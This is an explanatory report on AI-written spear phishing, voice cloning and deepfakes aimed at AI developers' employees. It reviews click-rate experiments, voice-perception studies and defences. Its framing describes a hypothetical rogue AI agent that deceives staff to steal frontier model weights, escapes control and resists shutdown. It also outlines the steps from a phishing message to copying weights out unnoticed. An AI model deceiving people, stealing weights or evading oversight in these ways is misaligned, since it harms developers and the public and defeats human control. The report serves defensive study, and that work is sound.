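# AI-generated phishing, voice cloning and impersonation aimed at employees of AI developers

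## What is the threat, and what would an attacker need from an employee?

Phishing means sending deceptive messages to get people to give up access to a computer system, run harmful software or send money. Language models now write such messages fluently, and other programs imitate the voices and faces of real people. AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), have a particular reason to worry because they keep files containing their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies those files can run the model. Employees have accounts on the systems around those files, and an outsider who fools the right employee might gain access to one of these accounts.

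The outsider may be an AI agent, which is a language model connected to software that lets it do things like run programs, browse the web and send messages. If an agent were running on rented or stolen computers with nobody in charge of it, and were less capable than the leading developers' newest models, it would gain a great deal by stealing the weights of a better model. It could try to do this by deceiving the staff who work near those weights.

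### Where the scenario comes from

The term "autonomous replication and adaptation" comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. An agent has this ability to the extent that it can make money, buy computing power with it, install its own weights on new machines, and change its approach when a plan fails. Kinniment and colleagues deliberately left out escaping from a developer because they wanted a measure that would still apply after someone had leaked or stolen the weights. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) dates the idea to July 2023 and notes that Anthropic's version put more emphasis on hacking and on deceiving humans.

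*Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes how an agent working inside a laboratory could steal its own weights by using compromised credentials to copy them to outside servers. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) notes that a rogue frontier system would have to smuggle out or recreate its weights before it could spread. An agent built on an open-weight model would not, because anyone can already download its weights, but open-weight models are not the most capable ones.

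*The Closing Window* (2026) describes AI systems that acquire computers and resist shutdown, a picture it credits to METR. It acknowledges that some of these systems might spread widely and still be far from able to do large-scale harm. A stolen frontier model could change that. The worry is that an agent too weak to cause a catastrophe by itself might be good enough at deception to fool an employee of a company with stronger models.

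RAND (2024), an American research institute, called the weights the "crown jewels" of an AI organisation, mostly because training a model is so expensive. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. A thief avoids that expense and needs only two more things: the model's architecture, which is the structure the weights fit into, and the computing power to run it. The thief might infer the architecture from the weights themselves, and RAND put the cost of computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of a word). These are 2024 figures for models long since overtaken, but the large gap between the cost of training a model and the cost of running a copy matters more than the exact amounts.

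Running a stolen model is harder for a fugitive agent than for a company, though. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* warns that the most capable models may need specialised infrastructure and far more hardware. *The Closing Window* argues that a catastrophically dangerous model could very likely run on a cluster nobody monitors. These claims are compatible, since the agent would still have to pay for or steal the unmonitored cluster. The stolen model would also have whatever goals and refusals its developer trained into it, so it might not serve the agent that stole it. The agent could retrain it, but that takes more computing power and some skill. The theft could still be worthwhile, but becoming the better model would take more than stealing its weights.

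In a very early METR test of deception, Kinniment and colleagues included targeted phishing among twelve tasks for AI agents. The agent had to obtain the login of a university student, who had consented, while the testers intercepted its emails and simulated the replies. In one run, an agent built on GPT-4 took more than a hundred actions. It made a sensible plan, but then researched a different person with the same name and used that person's details to personalise its message. It also refused to continue ten times, and the testers overrode each refusal because they were measuring ability rather than willingness. Someone with access to a model's weights can try to train such refusals away. The agents completed only the easiest of the twelve tasks, and Kinniment and colleagues ranked phishing near the hard end, almost as difficult as replication.

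That result is useless as a guide to present agents. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* cites a METR estimate that the length of task an agent can finish alone doubles roughly every four months, and frontier agents have since attempted to copy themselves out in controlled tests. But the choice of task is still relevant. Three years ago, METR already considered stealing a login by deception a fair test of whether an agent could sustain itself in the world. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists both deception and autonomous replication among the capabilities that could let an AI system escape control.

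### The kinds of deception

NIST, the American standards institute, lists several definitions of phishing, including tricking people into disclosing sensitive information "through deceptive computer-based means". IT Brew's *Phishing*, a trade-press glossary entry, gives a slightly broader definition that includes text messages and phone calls, and covers persuading someone to install malware (harmful software) as well as to reveal secrets. A common example is an email, supposedly from a parcel service, that asks thousands of people for their card details to release a nonexistent package.

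**Spear phishing** is phishing written for one person or a small group. IEEE, the engineers' association, quotes NIST's definition of it as any highly targeted phishing attack. For example, an accountant might get an email about an invoice from a supplier she deals with, apparently sent by the colleague who normally handles it. A message like that used to take an afternoon of research, so most people received generic phishing emails instead, such as fake parcel notices.

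**Voice phishing** does the same by telephone or voice message. A familiar example is a caller who claims to be from a bank's fraud department and asks the customer to read out a code. The caller doesn't need to imitate a particular person's voice, because the customer has never heard the bank's real staff. Similarly, a new employee at a large company won't know the voices of most of the IT department.

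**Voice cloning** is the use of software to speak in a particular person's voice, based on recordings of that person. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example now common in consumer warnings, a short clip in which a relative's voice urgently asks for money. **Deepfake** is the broader term for any audio, image or video that AI has made to show a real person saying or doing something they did not say or do. A common example is an advertisement in which a celebrity appears to recommend an investment scheme. The paper also mentions fake video made for live video chats to support a false identity, which is closer to what an employee might face.

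Voice cloning and deepfakes are tools that a person or an AI agent can use for phishing. Plenty of voice phishing uses no clone, so a defence that only detects synthetic speech will miss much of it. Calling the supposed colleague back on a number already on file works whether or not the voice is cloned.

### What a credential lets a thief do

A credential is anything that proves identity to a computer system. Some common kinds are far more useful than others to an attacker who obtains them remotely.

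| Credential | What it is | What a thief can do with it | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password | A secret the user types in | Try to log in from anywhere, repeatedly, until someone changes it; try it on the user's other accounts | A second proof of identity at login; a different password for every account |
| One-time code | A short number from an app or text message | Complete a single login, usually within a minute or so, and normally only with the password as well | Hardware keys in place of codes |
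| Session token | The digital pass a system issues after login, so that the user stays signed in | Act as the user, often without any password or code, until the pass expires or someone cancels it | Short lifetimes; tying the pass to the employee's own machine |
| Hardware key | A physical device whose cryptographic signature is valid only for the genuine site | Very little from a distance; the thief needs the device, and often its PIN too | Cancelling a lost device promptly |

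The session token is the least familiar of these and in some ways the most valuable, because the system issues it after the employee has passed the login checks. A company with excellent login checks can still be exposed to someone who copies the token from an employee's machine.

Programs have credentials too. *Signals in the Noise* describes a hypothetical agent that uses compromised API credentials, which are in effect passwords that one program presents to another. Engineers handle these credentials every day, and a copy forgotten in a file on a laptop may work for months. Companies address this by issuing short-lived credentials from a central store.

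An employee can also let an attacker in without handing over a credential. A support worker might reset a login for an attacker posing as a colleague who has lost a phone, or a manager might approve an access request because it seems to come from the right person. Here the attacker needs the employee's authority, so the most useful employee to deceive may be someone who has never worked with a model. The remedies are stricter identity checks before account recovery (getting a new login method after losing the old one) and two-person approval for sensitive actions.

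### Money, a login, or software on a machine

Discussions of AI-enabled deception tend not to distinguish between attacks with quite different goals. Jackson and colleagues list obtaining credentials, infecting devices and enabling financial transactions among the goals of phishing, and the differences matter a lot for an AI developer.

An attacker after money needs only one person who can make payments, and may succeed without logging in to anything. These cases are good evidence that people believe a fake message, voice or face, but weak evidence about break-ins, because a hardware key does not stop an authorised employee from making a transfer. A second approver and a call back to a known number do stop fraudulent transfers. General statistics don't help much either. Jackson and colleagues report that the FBI's complaint centre recorded 193,407 phishing and spoofing complaints in 2024,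 with losses of just over $70 million. That averages about $360 a complaint, which suggests ordinary people losing modest sums.

An attacker who seeks a login wants to be able to act as the employee, and any gain equivalent to the payment in a payment scam comes later, if at all. The account must have useful access rights and keep working long enough for the attacker to use them. The outcome depends almost entirely on the kind of credential, so results from companies that rely on passwords transfer poorly to companies that issue hardware keys.

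An attacker can get around the login by putting harmful software on an employee's machine. Once the employee opens an attachment or installs a program, the attacker may be able to act from a computer the company trusts, through sessions the employee has already opened. Companies defend against this by allowing only approved software to run and by monitoring machines for unusual behaviour. This aim overlaps with stealing credentials. IEEE notes that credential theft often precedes an attack with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files for payment. But a study showing that people type passwords into a false page does not show that they would install a program, or the reverse.

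Money may be a more sensible target than model weights for a rogue agent. "Make money" comes first on METR's list, and an agent with funds could rent computers and run an open-weight model without targeting a frontier developer. Only the second and third aims on the list would give it a reason to seek the developer's weights.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, examines the techniques behind AI progress, which are spread across documents, chats and people's heads. An employee can reveal these techniques in conversation, so an attacker may not need credentials. Experts consulted for the study rated weaknesses in personnel and process as highly feasible routes for attackers at every skill level, including amateurs. That rating can't be assumed to apply to model weights, which a company can keep in a few guarded places and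 an employee can't disclose in conversation.

### From a message to the weights

For phishing to end in a stolen model, all of the following has to happen.

1. The message or call arrives, past whatever filters the company uses.
2. The employee believes it.
3. The employee acts on it, by typing in a password, say, or running a file or approving a request.
4. The action gives the attacker usable access. A password without the second proof of identity may give none, and neither does an expired session token.
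5. That access reaches the weights, either directly or by way of further accounts and machines.
6. A copy leaves the company without anyone noticing in time to stop it. RAND observes that frontier models take up terabytes of storage, which makes copying easier to monitor or prevent.

The order of the steps is simplified. An attacker may repeat steps 1 to 4 several times, using one employee's account to deceive the next, and may use malware instead of logging in. Still, completing the first half does not get an attacker through any of the second, where the obstacles are mostly technical and do not depend on how convincing the message was.

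Most studies measure only step 2 or step 3. They either ask people to judge whether a message or voice is genuine, or send messages and count clicks. The experiments on targeted messages that Jackson and colleagues review report a click-through rate, the share of recipients who open the link. Opening a link is about the mildest way to act on a message, and many people who click will type nothing into the page that follows. Counts of attacks belong to step 1, because they measure attempts. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, observed about 1.13 million phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2025, roughly four times as many as in the same quarter of 2020.

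Evidence for the later steps comes from RAND's study of weight theft, which drew on interviews with 32 experts and a search for real attacks that had used each method against some digital system. The study identified 38 ways to get at the weights, in nine categories. According to a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, traditional social engineering (manipulating people into giving access) is one entry under "Compromising Existing Credentials", alongside guessing passwords and widening access that an intruder already has.

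## Does AI-written spear phishing work as well as a human expert's?

The claim that AI writes phishing emails as well as a human expert comes mainly from one experiment on 101 people. It showed that a language model can research a stranger and write an email that the stranger is quite likely to click on. But it was too small to show that AI and experts are equally good, and its experts did a different job from the AI. In a much larger experiment, a human and several small language models did the same job, and the human's emails had more than twice the click rate of the models' emails.

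### An experiment on 101 volunteers

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues described the smaller experiment in a 2024 preprint, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, and more fully in a 2026 journal article, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*. They recruited volunteers through flyers and mailing lists at universities, and offered each a $5 gift card or donation. The volunteers stated their affiliation and main field of work, and agreed to receive "targeted marketing emails". The researchers told them only afterwards that the emails had imitated phishing and that a program had recorded their clicks.

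Each volunteer got one of four kinds of email, chosen at random. The control email was reworked spam about a research workshop. For the expert group, the researchers wrote an invitation to join a research project, following published guidelines on persuasion. For the automated group, a program built on GPT-4o searched the web for each person and compiled a profile, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet used to write the email. The last group got emails produced in the same way, except that two of the researchers could correct the profile or the text before the emails were sent.

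| Email | Clicked | Click rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control (reworked spam) | 3 of 26 | 12% | 4% to 29% |
| Human experts | 13 of 24 | 54% | 35% to 72% |
| Fully automated AI | 14 of 26 | 54% | 35% to 71% |
| AI with human help | 14 of 25 | 56% | 37% to 73% |

The paper states the count for the expert group, and the other counts follow from its percentages.

The program's profiles were accurate and useful in 88% of cases. In another 8% it found the right person but little about them, and in 4% it found the wrong person. That is a big improvement on METR's 2023 test, in which a GPT-4 agent confused its target with someone of the same name. The volunteers profiled by the program had made the search easier by stating their affiliation and field, but someone targeting an AI developer's staff would also know the employer and probably the type of work.

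Human help added almost nothing. The AI group with human help and the one without it each produced 14 clicks. The two researchers changed the text of 48% of the emails in the human-assisted group, and three-quarters of those changes were minor, often a word or two.

The emails were "fully automated" in that nobody worked on them individually, but people had spent roughly 260 hours building the program, much of it on the instructions it gave the model. An AI agent working alone would have to do that work too. On the other hand, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet date from 2024, and much better models have since replaced them. An agent weaker than an AI developer's newest model could still write better emails than those two did.

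### How much does 54% against 54% prove?

With groups this small, two identical click rates could easily hide a large difference. A 95% interval gives the range of true rates that fit reasonably well with an observed one. For the expert emails, 13 of 24 people clicked, so the rate *p* is 0.54 and the group size *n* is 24:

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.54 × 0.46/24) ≈ 0.10

95% interval ≈ 0.54 ± 1.96 × 0.10, or about 34% to 74%

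Heiding and colleagues use Wilson's method, which copes better with small groups and gives 35% to 72%.

The difference between two groups is even less certain than either group's rate. Its standard error is √(0.10² + 0.10²), or about 0.14, so the 95% interval extends about 28 percentage points in each direction. The AI's emails could have been far worse than the experts', or far better. The researchers would have needed nearly 400 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a ten-point gap. They had chosen the sample size expecting a large effect, which was reasonable for comparing tailored emails with spam. In that comparison, the automated emails clearly outperformed the control, by 42 points with an interval of about 20 to 65.

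A mistake in the expert emails makes the comparison harder to interpret. In 11 of the 24, the link accidentally extended over the rest of the text. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the 13 who got the email as intended. Heiding and colleagues point out that this difference could easily be chance. But if the mistake did increase clicks, the click rate for the experts' intended email was closer to 38%, and the AI did better than the experts.

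The bigger problem is that the experts wrote one email for their whole group, about a cross-disciplinary project that would suit almost any student or researcher. The AI wrote a separate email for each person, using the projects, interests and collaborators it had found online. When asked about their reactions, about 40% of people in the AI groups mentioned that the personal details had made them trust the email, compared with about 20% in the expert group. So the experiment compared a good mass email with individually tailored ones. It didn't test emails that a human had tailored to each person, although a serious attacker targeting a handful of engineers would spend time on each of them.

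The volunteers were also unusually receptive. They had signed up for emails and said what they worked on, so they roughly expected a message from a stranger about their field. The researchers had predicted a click rate below 5% for the control email, which was spam, but it was 12%. They took this as a sign that crude phishing still works on busy people, but it could equally be because people who sign up for emails are more likely to click on them. About 28% of the volunteers worked in technology or computer science, the closest match to an AI developer's staff, but the paper gives no separate click rates for them.

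#### The earlier experiment, in which humans won

Several of the same researchers had run a similar test the year before, with a different result. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) compared emails written by GPT-4 with emails that people designed using one of the same persuasion guidelines. According to a summary in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), 112 people took part, and click rates reached 44% for GPT-4's emails and 79% for the human-designed ones.

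The gap between AI and the human experts closed mostly because the human rate fell by 25 points between the two experiments, while the AI rate rose by about ten. The emails and the volunteers had both changed, and two small experiments can't establish a trend, so the results don't show that AI caught up with the experts within a year.

Heiding and colleagues also graded the text of the emails. They would have left 71% of the 2024 emails unchanged, compared with 25% of those from 2023. This is better evidence that the models had improved, but it relies on the researchers' own judgement. The 2023 grades split into exactly 25%, 50% and 25%, which suggests that the researchers graded very few emails. At one point the journal version compares the 88% accuracy of the profiles with this 25%, but the 25% is for the text of emails, and the paper has no figure for profiles from 2023.

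#### The same 54% in industry reports

The 54% figure recurs in other writing about AI and phishing. Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025) introduced the company's annual Digital Defense Report, which covers July 2024 to June 2025. In material on that year's threats, Microsoft gives a click rate of 54% for "AI-automated" phishing emails and 12% for standard ones, and describes this as a 4.5-fold increase. SC Media's *Higher phishing success, profitability seen with AI emails* repeated the figures and the claim that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable.

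All of these numbers match the ones in Heiding and colleagues' preprint, including the 50. The 4.5 matches the ratio of the preprint's rounded percentages, although the underlying clicks give 4.7. Microsoft very probably took its figures from this experiment, though the match isn't proof. The comparison therefore appears to be based on 52 university volunteers rather than on real attacks Microsoft observed, and it shouldn't count as a second piece of evidence.

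### A test on a whole university

Czybik and colleagues ran a far larger experiment, on 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany, including researchers, administrators, technicians and working students. None had volunteered, because the experiment was part of the university's compulsory phishing training.

The researchers found public information online about 4,010 of the employees. For 3,310 of them, a chain of small open-weight models extracted details from web pages, compiled a profile and wrote a personalized email. A senior researcher with expertise in phishing wrote to another 100, using the same kind of public information and the same invented senders as the AI, with a limit of seven minutes per email. Everyone else got a generic message, either a password-reset notice written by a person or a survey invitation written by GPT-4o.

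| Email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised, by a human | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Personalised, by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Generic, by a human | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |

(The paper's main figure for the personalised AI emails is 10.0%, because it divides by the number sent.)

The human clearly did better here. Few of the emails were handwritten, but the 95% interval for the human rate, about 17% to 34%, is still well above the AI's. However, the expert had only seven minutes per email, and the models were small even for their time, with between 3 and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The researchers chose models they could run themselves, partly to satisfy the university's privacy rules and partly because a real attacker might not want a commercial provider to see the work. In a small side trial,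 ChatGPT produced better profiles. Czybik and colleagues therefore treat the AI rate as a lower bound, which seems right. They also treat the human rate as an upper bound on what better models could achieve, which seems less justified, because such models could outperform one researcher working that quickly.

Czybik and colleagues somewhat overstate the gain from personalisation when they say in their abstract that it "almost triples" the click rate. Most of the generic emails went to employees with no public information, who may differ from the others in how they use email. The researchers also sent the generic messages to a separate group of 600 employees who did have public information, and 32 of the 547 emails that arrived got a click, or 5.9%. Compared with that group, the AI-personalised emails got clicks at about 1.8 times the rate. The difference is still much too large to be chance,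 but some of it may come from the subject matter, since a conference invitation and a password reset appeal to people for different reasons. The paper also gives a multiple of 2.74, which includes the 100 handwritten emails, and BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary from the research institute behind the study, gives 2.4.

The university warned everyone a week beforehand that phishing training was coming and told them to delete anything suspicious, which probably lowered the click rates. It also exempted the messages from its spam filter, but this can't have mattered much, because the filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails when the researchers tested it.

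Surprisingly, the personalised AI emails worked least well on employees with the most public information. These employees clicked on only 6.3% of them, compared with 12.7% for employees with little public information and 12.1% for those with a moderate amount. When Czybik and colleagues compared the profiles with the emails, they found that the models tended to paraphrase rich profiles and lose the specifics. Prominent people may also be more careful or get more unsolicited invitations, although they responded to the generic emails only slightly less often, and that difference could be chance. The result would be reassuring for researchers at AI developers, who often have extensive public profiles, but it may not carry over to them because better models should be better at picking out the one detail that matters. Czybik and colleagues advise organisations to keep publishing names and roles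 where necessary and to leave out personal details that serve no purpose.

### Why the click rates differ so much

Automated spear phishing had a click rate of 54% among volunteers in one experiment and about 10% among university staff in the other. Better models explain some of the difference, but the audience must explain a lot of it, because the crude emails also did about three times as well with the volunteers.

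Results from companies vary just as widely. *The Impact of Emerging Phishing Threats* (Weinz, Zannone and colleagues, 2025) tested employees of three organisations with traditional phishing emails, QR-code phishing and emails written by a language model. According to the review by Czybik and colleagues, the study reached 36,699 people and found click rates above 30%, particularly in the smaller companies. The model's emails did better than the traditional ones in some cases. These emails used fixed templates with no personal details, yet some got about three times the click rate of the personalised AI emails in Braunschweig. The recipients' backgrounds and the training their employer has given them seem to matter at least as much as who wrote the message.

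No published experiment has tested the staff of an AI developer. They may be more suspicious than university employees, or just busier, so a click rate from either experiment is a poor prediction for them. In both experiments, personalised emails got more clicks than generic ones sent to the same sort of people, and that comparison is more useful than either click rate.

### What people say they would do

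In two studies from 2026, people gave their opinions of AI-written phishing emails. Such studies can test details that would be unethical to send to real inboxes, but they measure judgement or intention rather than behaviour.

In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 American workers to name their employer, their job, a coworker and a shared project. GPT-4o used these details to write eight emails for each person, who rated them knowing that all were simulated phishing. Participants said they would open the link in 31.9% of cases when the email was based only on their workplace. This rose to about 36% when their name and job title were added, stayed there when their responsibilities were added, and reached 43.0% with the coworker and the project.

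The increase is more informative than the percentages. Over four in ten is a strange rate for messages that people know to be fake, and it is about four times the rate at which staff in Braunschweig actually clicked on personalised AI emails. An outside attacker would also have to identify the coworker and the project without the target's help, and a mistake can give the message away. One participant rejected a message because it mentioned lesson plans, which weren't part of that person's job. Participants also distrusted emails about things their colleagues would normally handle by chat or phone. In 58 of 62 comments about the choice of channel, they counted it against the message. Settled habits about which channel to use for which requests therefore give a company some protection, provided staff use the normal channel to check.

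The drop in reporting should worry security teams more. Among people who would not have clicked, the share who would have reported the email fell from 37% to 28% as the personal detail increased, and more said they would just delete it. Deleting a phishing email keeps that employee safe but doesn't warn colleagues who get a similar one.

Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, took public Instagram posts from 200 people and had five models write nearly 18,000 phishing emails based on them. All five models are now old, and GPT-4 did best overall. In a test with 70 raters, a sample of these emails scored 2.75 out of 5 for suspiciousness, while real phishing emails scored 4.44. But the real emails came from a database of reported phishing, which leaves out any message that aroused no suspicion. The raters also did not know the people in the posts and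 could not tell whether the personal details were true.

One result shows that such ratings are weak evidence. The raters who saw the AI emails found them slightly less suspicious than genuine, harmless business emails, which scored 3.11. Phishing is unlikely to look more honest than ordinary office emails, so people are probably bad at judging an email meant for someone else.

### What a phishing email costs and earns

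The evidence that AI makes spear phishing faster and cheaper is much stronger than the evidence that it matches human experts. Heiding and colleagues timed themselves doing the program's work by hand for four targets. They took about 23 minutes to research each person and another 10 to write the email. Checking and correcting the AI's work took them under three minutes, or 92% less time, and the fully automated version cost about four cents per email in model fees. Czybik and colleagues put the cost at about three cents per email with small models, which took 45 seconds per email on a single graphics processor.

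Heiding and colleagues went on to estimate an attacker's profits. In their model, the expected income from one email is the chance of a click, multiplied by the chance that a click leads to a payoff, multiplied by the size of the payoff. They put the payoff at $136, an industry estimate for ordinary phishing, and their middle estimate for the chance that a click pays off is 2.35%. An email from either the experts or the AI therefore earns about the same:

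0.54 × 0.0235 × $136 ≈ $1.73

The automated system makes more money than an expert because it is faster. At the model's assumed rates, an expert produces two emails an hour and the system, with a minute of human attention for each, produces sixty. The expert makes about $3.40 an hour and the system about $100, before subtracting what the attacker could have earned in an ordinary job. Large multiples like "up to 50 times" come from this difference in speed. They hold only if there are plenty of people to write to and the emails are just as good at any scale.

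The attacker also has to build the system first, which the researchers estimated would cost $16,120, based on their own experience. At the middle estimate, the attacker would recover this cost after about 9,900 targets, and at the lowest, after about 45,900. The researchers acknowledge that the payoff per email would fall if more people learned to defend themselves.

Little of this applies to the theft of model weights. Heiding and colleagues say that espionage falls outside their model, and $136 is obviously the wrong payoff for a frontier model. An intelligence service that wanted the weights could always pay for half an hour of an expert's time for each engineer, so it gains relatively little from four-cent emails. Cheap automation matters more to an attacker with no expert to call on, such as an AI agent acting alone. The agent could research every employee it can find, including support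 staff a human team might skip.

### From a click to a credential

In the two field experiments, the link led the volunteers to a survey and the university's employees to training material. Neither page asked for a password, so neither experiment measured how many people would have entered one.

Some people click without believing the message. In Braunschweig, the training page invited people who clicked to fill in a survey about their motives. Very few of those who had clicked on a personalised AI email answered, but they rated interest well above avoiding trouble or completing a task. Typing a password into an unfamiliar page takes more trust than opening a link out of curiosity.

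Heiding and colleagues found no credible estimate for this step of their profit model in phishing research, so they used figures from online marketing, where the share of clicks that lead to a sale or similar result ranges from 0.6% in real estate to 7.9% in food and drink. If phishing worked the same way, 100 emails with a 54% click rate would produce between 0.3 and 4.3 successes. The highest estimate is 13 times the lowest, a far larger gap than any plausible difference between AI and expert writers. There is also no strong reason to think phishing does work the same way. People who were fooled by the email might be easier to fool again, or they might notice the deception when they see the page.

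The quality of the writing also matters less when an attacker can email many people and needs only one to click. If each of 20 employees independently has a 10% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. With generic emails and a 4% chance each, it is still 56%. More emails also give staff more chances to report one, which is a good reason to make reporting easy and to act on the first report. Czybik and colleagues recommend that organisations assume some people will click, and limit the damage by requiring a second proof of identity for every critical service, giving each account only the access its owner needs, and dividing the network so that an intruder can't move freely between machines.

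## What have cloned voices and faces been used to steal?

As far as outsiders can tell, cloned voices and faces have mostly been used to steal money. In the best-documented case, the British engineering firm Arup lost about US$25 million after an employee joined a video meeting full of fake colleagues, but the thieves never got into its computers. Attackers have also used them to try to steal logins or get software onto someone's machine. Those cases matter more to an AI developer, but there are fewer of them, and it is often unclear whether AI was involved.

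### Can people recognise a cloned voice?

Researchers use two kinds of test to find out whether voice clones fool people, and the results are rather different. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) used both in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*. They cloned the voices of 220 people in the United States with a commercial service, using two recordings of each person. One group of 304 listeners, who had not been told that some voices were artificial, heard pairs of clips and said whether the same person was speaking in both. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of that speaker, they judged them to be the same person about 80% of the time. They seldom made that mistake with two real people who sounded alike (the median was 11%). A second group of 300 knew that some voices were AI-generated and heard one clip at a time. They correctly identified 60.8% of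 the clones and 67.4% of the real voices.

An employee who answers the phone is more like someone in the first group, because they may wonder who is calling but probably not whether the caller is a person.

*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) found a lower figure for the same question. Its 1,290 listeners compared recordings of 100 public figures with clones from a different commercial system, and took the clone for the real speaker in 59% of responses. When both clips were genuine, listeners recognised them as the same person 91% of the time if they came from the same recording, but only 69% of the time if they came from different interviews, about ten points above the figure for clones. People sound different from one day and one microphone to the next, so a slightly wrong voice is weak evidence of a clone.

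In both experiments, the listeners mostly didn't know the speakers. Tang and Groh cite earlier research showing that people match real voices better when they know the speaker, so a clone of a close colleague should be harder to pass off than these results suggest. A clone of an executive whom most staff have heard only in company-wide meetings is closer to the experiments' conditions.

Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found almost no difference between clones and people. Fifty British listeners called 62% of real voices human, and 58% of clones. A standard measure of how well people can tell two things apart, *d*′ ("d-prime"), converts each share to a position on the normal curve, *z*, and subtracts:

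*d*′ = *z*(0.62) − *z*(0.58) ≈ 0.31 − 0.20 ≈ 0.10

A value of zero means that people can't tell the two apart, and 0.10 was not statistically distinguishable from zero in a group of 50. A similar group scored 1.30 with generic AI voices, which don't copy anyone in particular. Lavan and colleagues had removed breaths and background noise, which listeners might have used as clues, from all the recordings.

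The largest of these studies, *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 players of an online game, who heard one clip at a time and called it real or fake. Players caught 71.2% of the fakes, almost the same as in a 2021 version of the game. That average is a little misleading because it covers 138 speech systems of very different quality. For commercial systems, which are the easiest to get hold of, the rate was 61.3%. Judgements of real speech changed more, with players calling 36% of genuine recordings fake, up from 27% in 2021.

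With that many false alarms, a company could not rely on employees to detect clones by ear. Suppose one work call in 1,000 uses a cloned voice, and employees judge calls as accurately as the players judged clips. Out of a million calls, 1,000 would be clones, and employees would catch 613 of them. They would also doubt about 359,000 genuine callers, or 585 for every clone they catch. Real employees are surely less suspicious than people playing a game in which half the clips are fake, so they would raise fewer false alarms and miss more clones.

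Practice helps a little. Players scored 67% in their first five rounds and 71% after fifteen, although the better players may have played longer. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to AI voices but did not make their answers more accurate.

In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), 22 people heard the openings of 16 scam calls, half in AI voices and half read by human speakers. They correctly identified whether the voice was AI or human only 37.5% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. But the human speakers were reading a script with the "ums" and pauses already written in, which may have made them sound artificial. The study also used only two human voices and two AI ones, so the result could easily come from the choice of voices.

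### Faces on video

*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, could spot recent AI video. In each session, a volunteer watched 30 silent five-second clips of a person speaking, half of them fake. The volunteers recognised 76.0% of the real videos from the new collection but only 52.6% of the AI-generated ones. They caught 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes from two other recent collections, which rely more on altering a real face.

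Shykula and colleagues describe 52.6% as near chance, which slightly overstates the problem. People who were guessing would have called real and AI videos fake equally often. These volunteers called 24% of the real videos and 53% of the AI ones fake, so they could tell them apart to some extent. The exception was clips from a freely downloadable model that animates a still image of a real person. Volunteers called only 25% of these fake, about the same as for real footage. That figure comes from 107 answers, so the true rate could be several points higher or lower, but it matters because an impersonator would also want to animate a picture of a real person.

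Other results are more encouraging. In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), 24 viewers judged 81% of videos correctly overall, although they caught only 46% of the fakes in one set of clips. The age of the fakes matters a lot, and a recent study may use old ones. *Is this real?*, published in January 2026, had 1,901 students rate clips from a collection released in 2020, and *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026) took some of its clips from the same collection. Such experiments can show how people judge older face swaps, but they are a poor guide to what an employee might see now.

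None of these viewers could speak to the person on the screen. An employee in a meeting could ask a question, which until recently would have been awkward for an impersonator. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026) reports that one public photo and a consumer graphics card are now enough to swap a face live during a video call. The researchers ran 108 live sessions to test which requests, such as turning the head or covering part of the face, help expose a swap.

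### When an AI system makes the call

A language model connected to a telephone can answer questions, which even a convincing recording can't do. Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* ("vishing" means voice phishing), built such a system from commercial services and a version of GPT-4. It used ready-made voices and did not imitate anyone.

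Researchers paid 240 people to play a secretary at an invented company and gave them a sheet of public and secret information. Each participant took three calls without knowing that the callers were AI. Two calls were harmless, and in the third the caller tried to get one secret: the chief executive's direct number, the secretary's social security number, or the secretary's username and password. The participants were split into four groups of 60, each given stronger warnings than the one before. The first group was told only to be professional, while the fourth was told that attackers had already deceived the company by phone and that protecting its information was part of the job.

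In all, 124 people (52%) gave the secret away. The counts for each secret follow from the paper's breakdown of the calls that failed, with 20 people in each cell:

| Warning | Executive's number | Social security number | Username and password | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 14 | 14 | 46 of 60 |
| Keep confidential information from strangers | 17 | 10 | 8 | 35 of 60 |
| The same, with examples such as passwords | 8 | 8 | 7 | 23 of 60 |
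| The company has been attacked by phone before | 6 | 8 | 6 | 20 of 60 |

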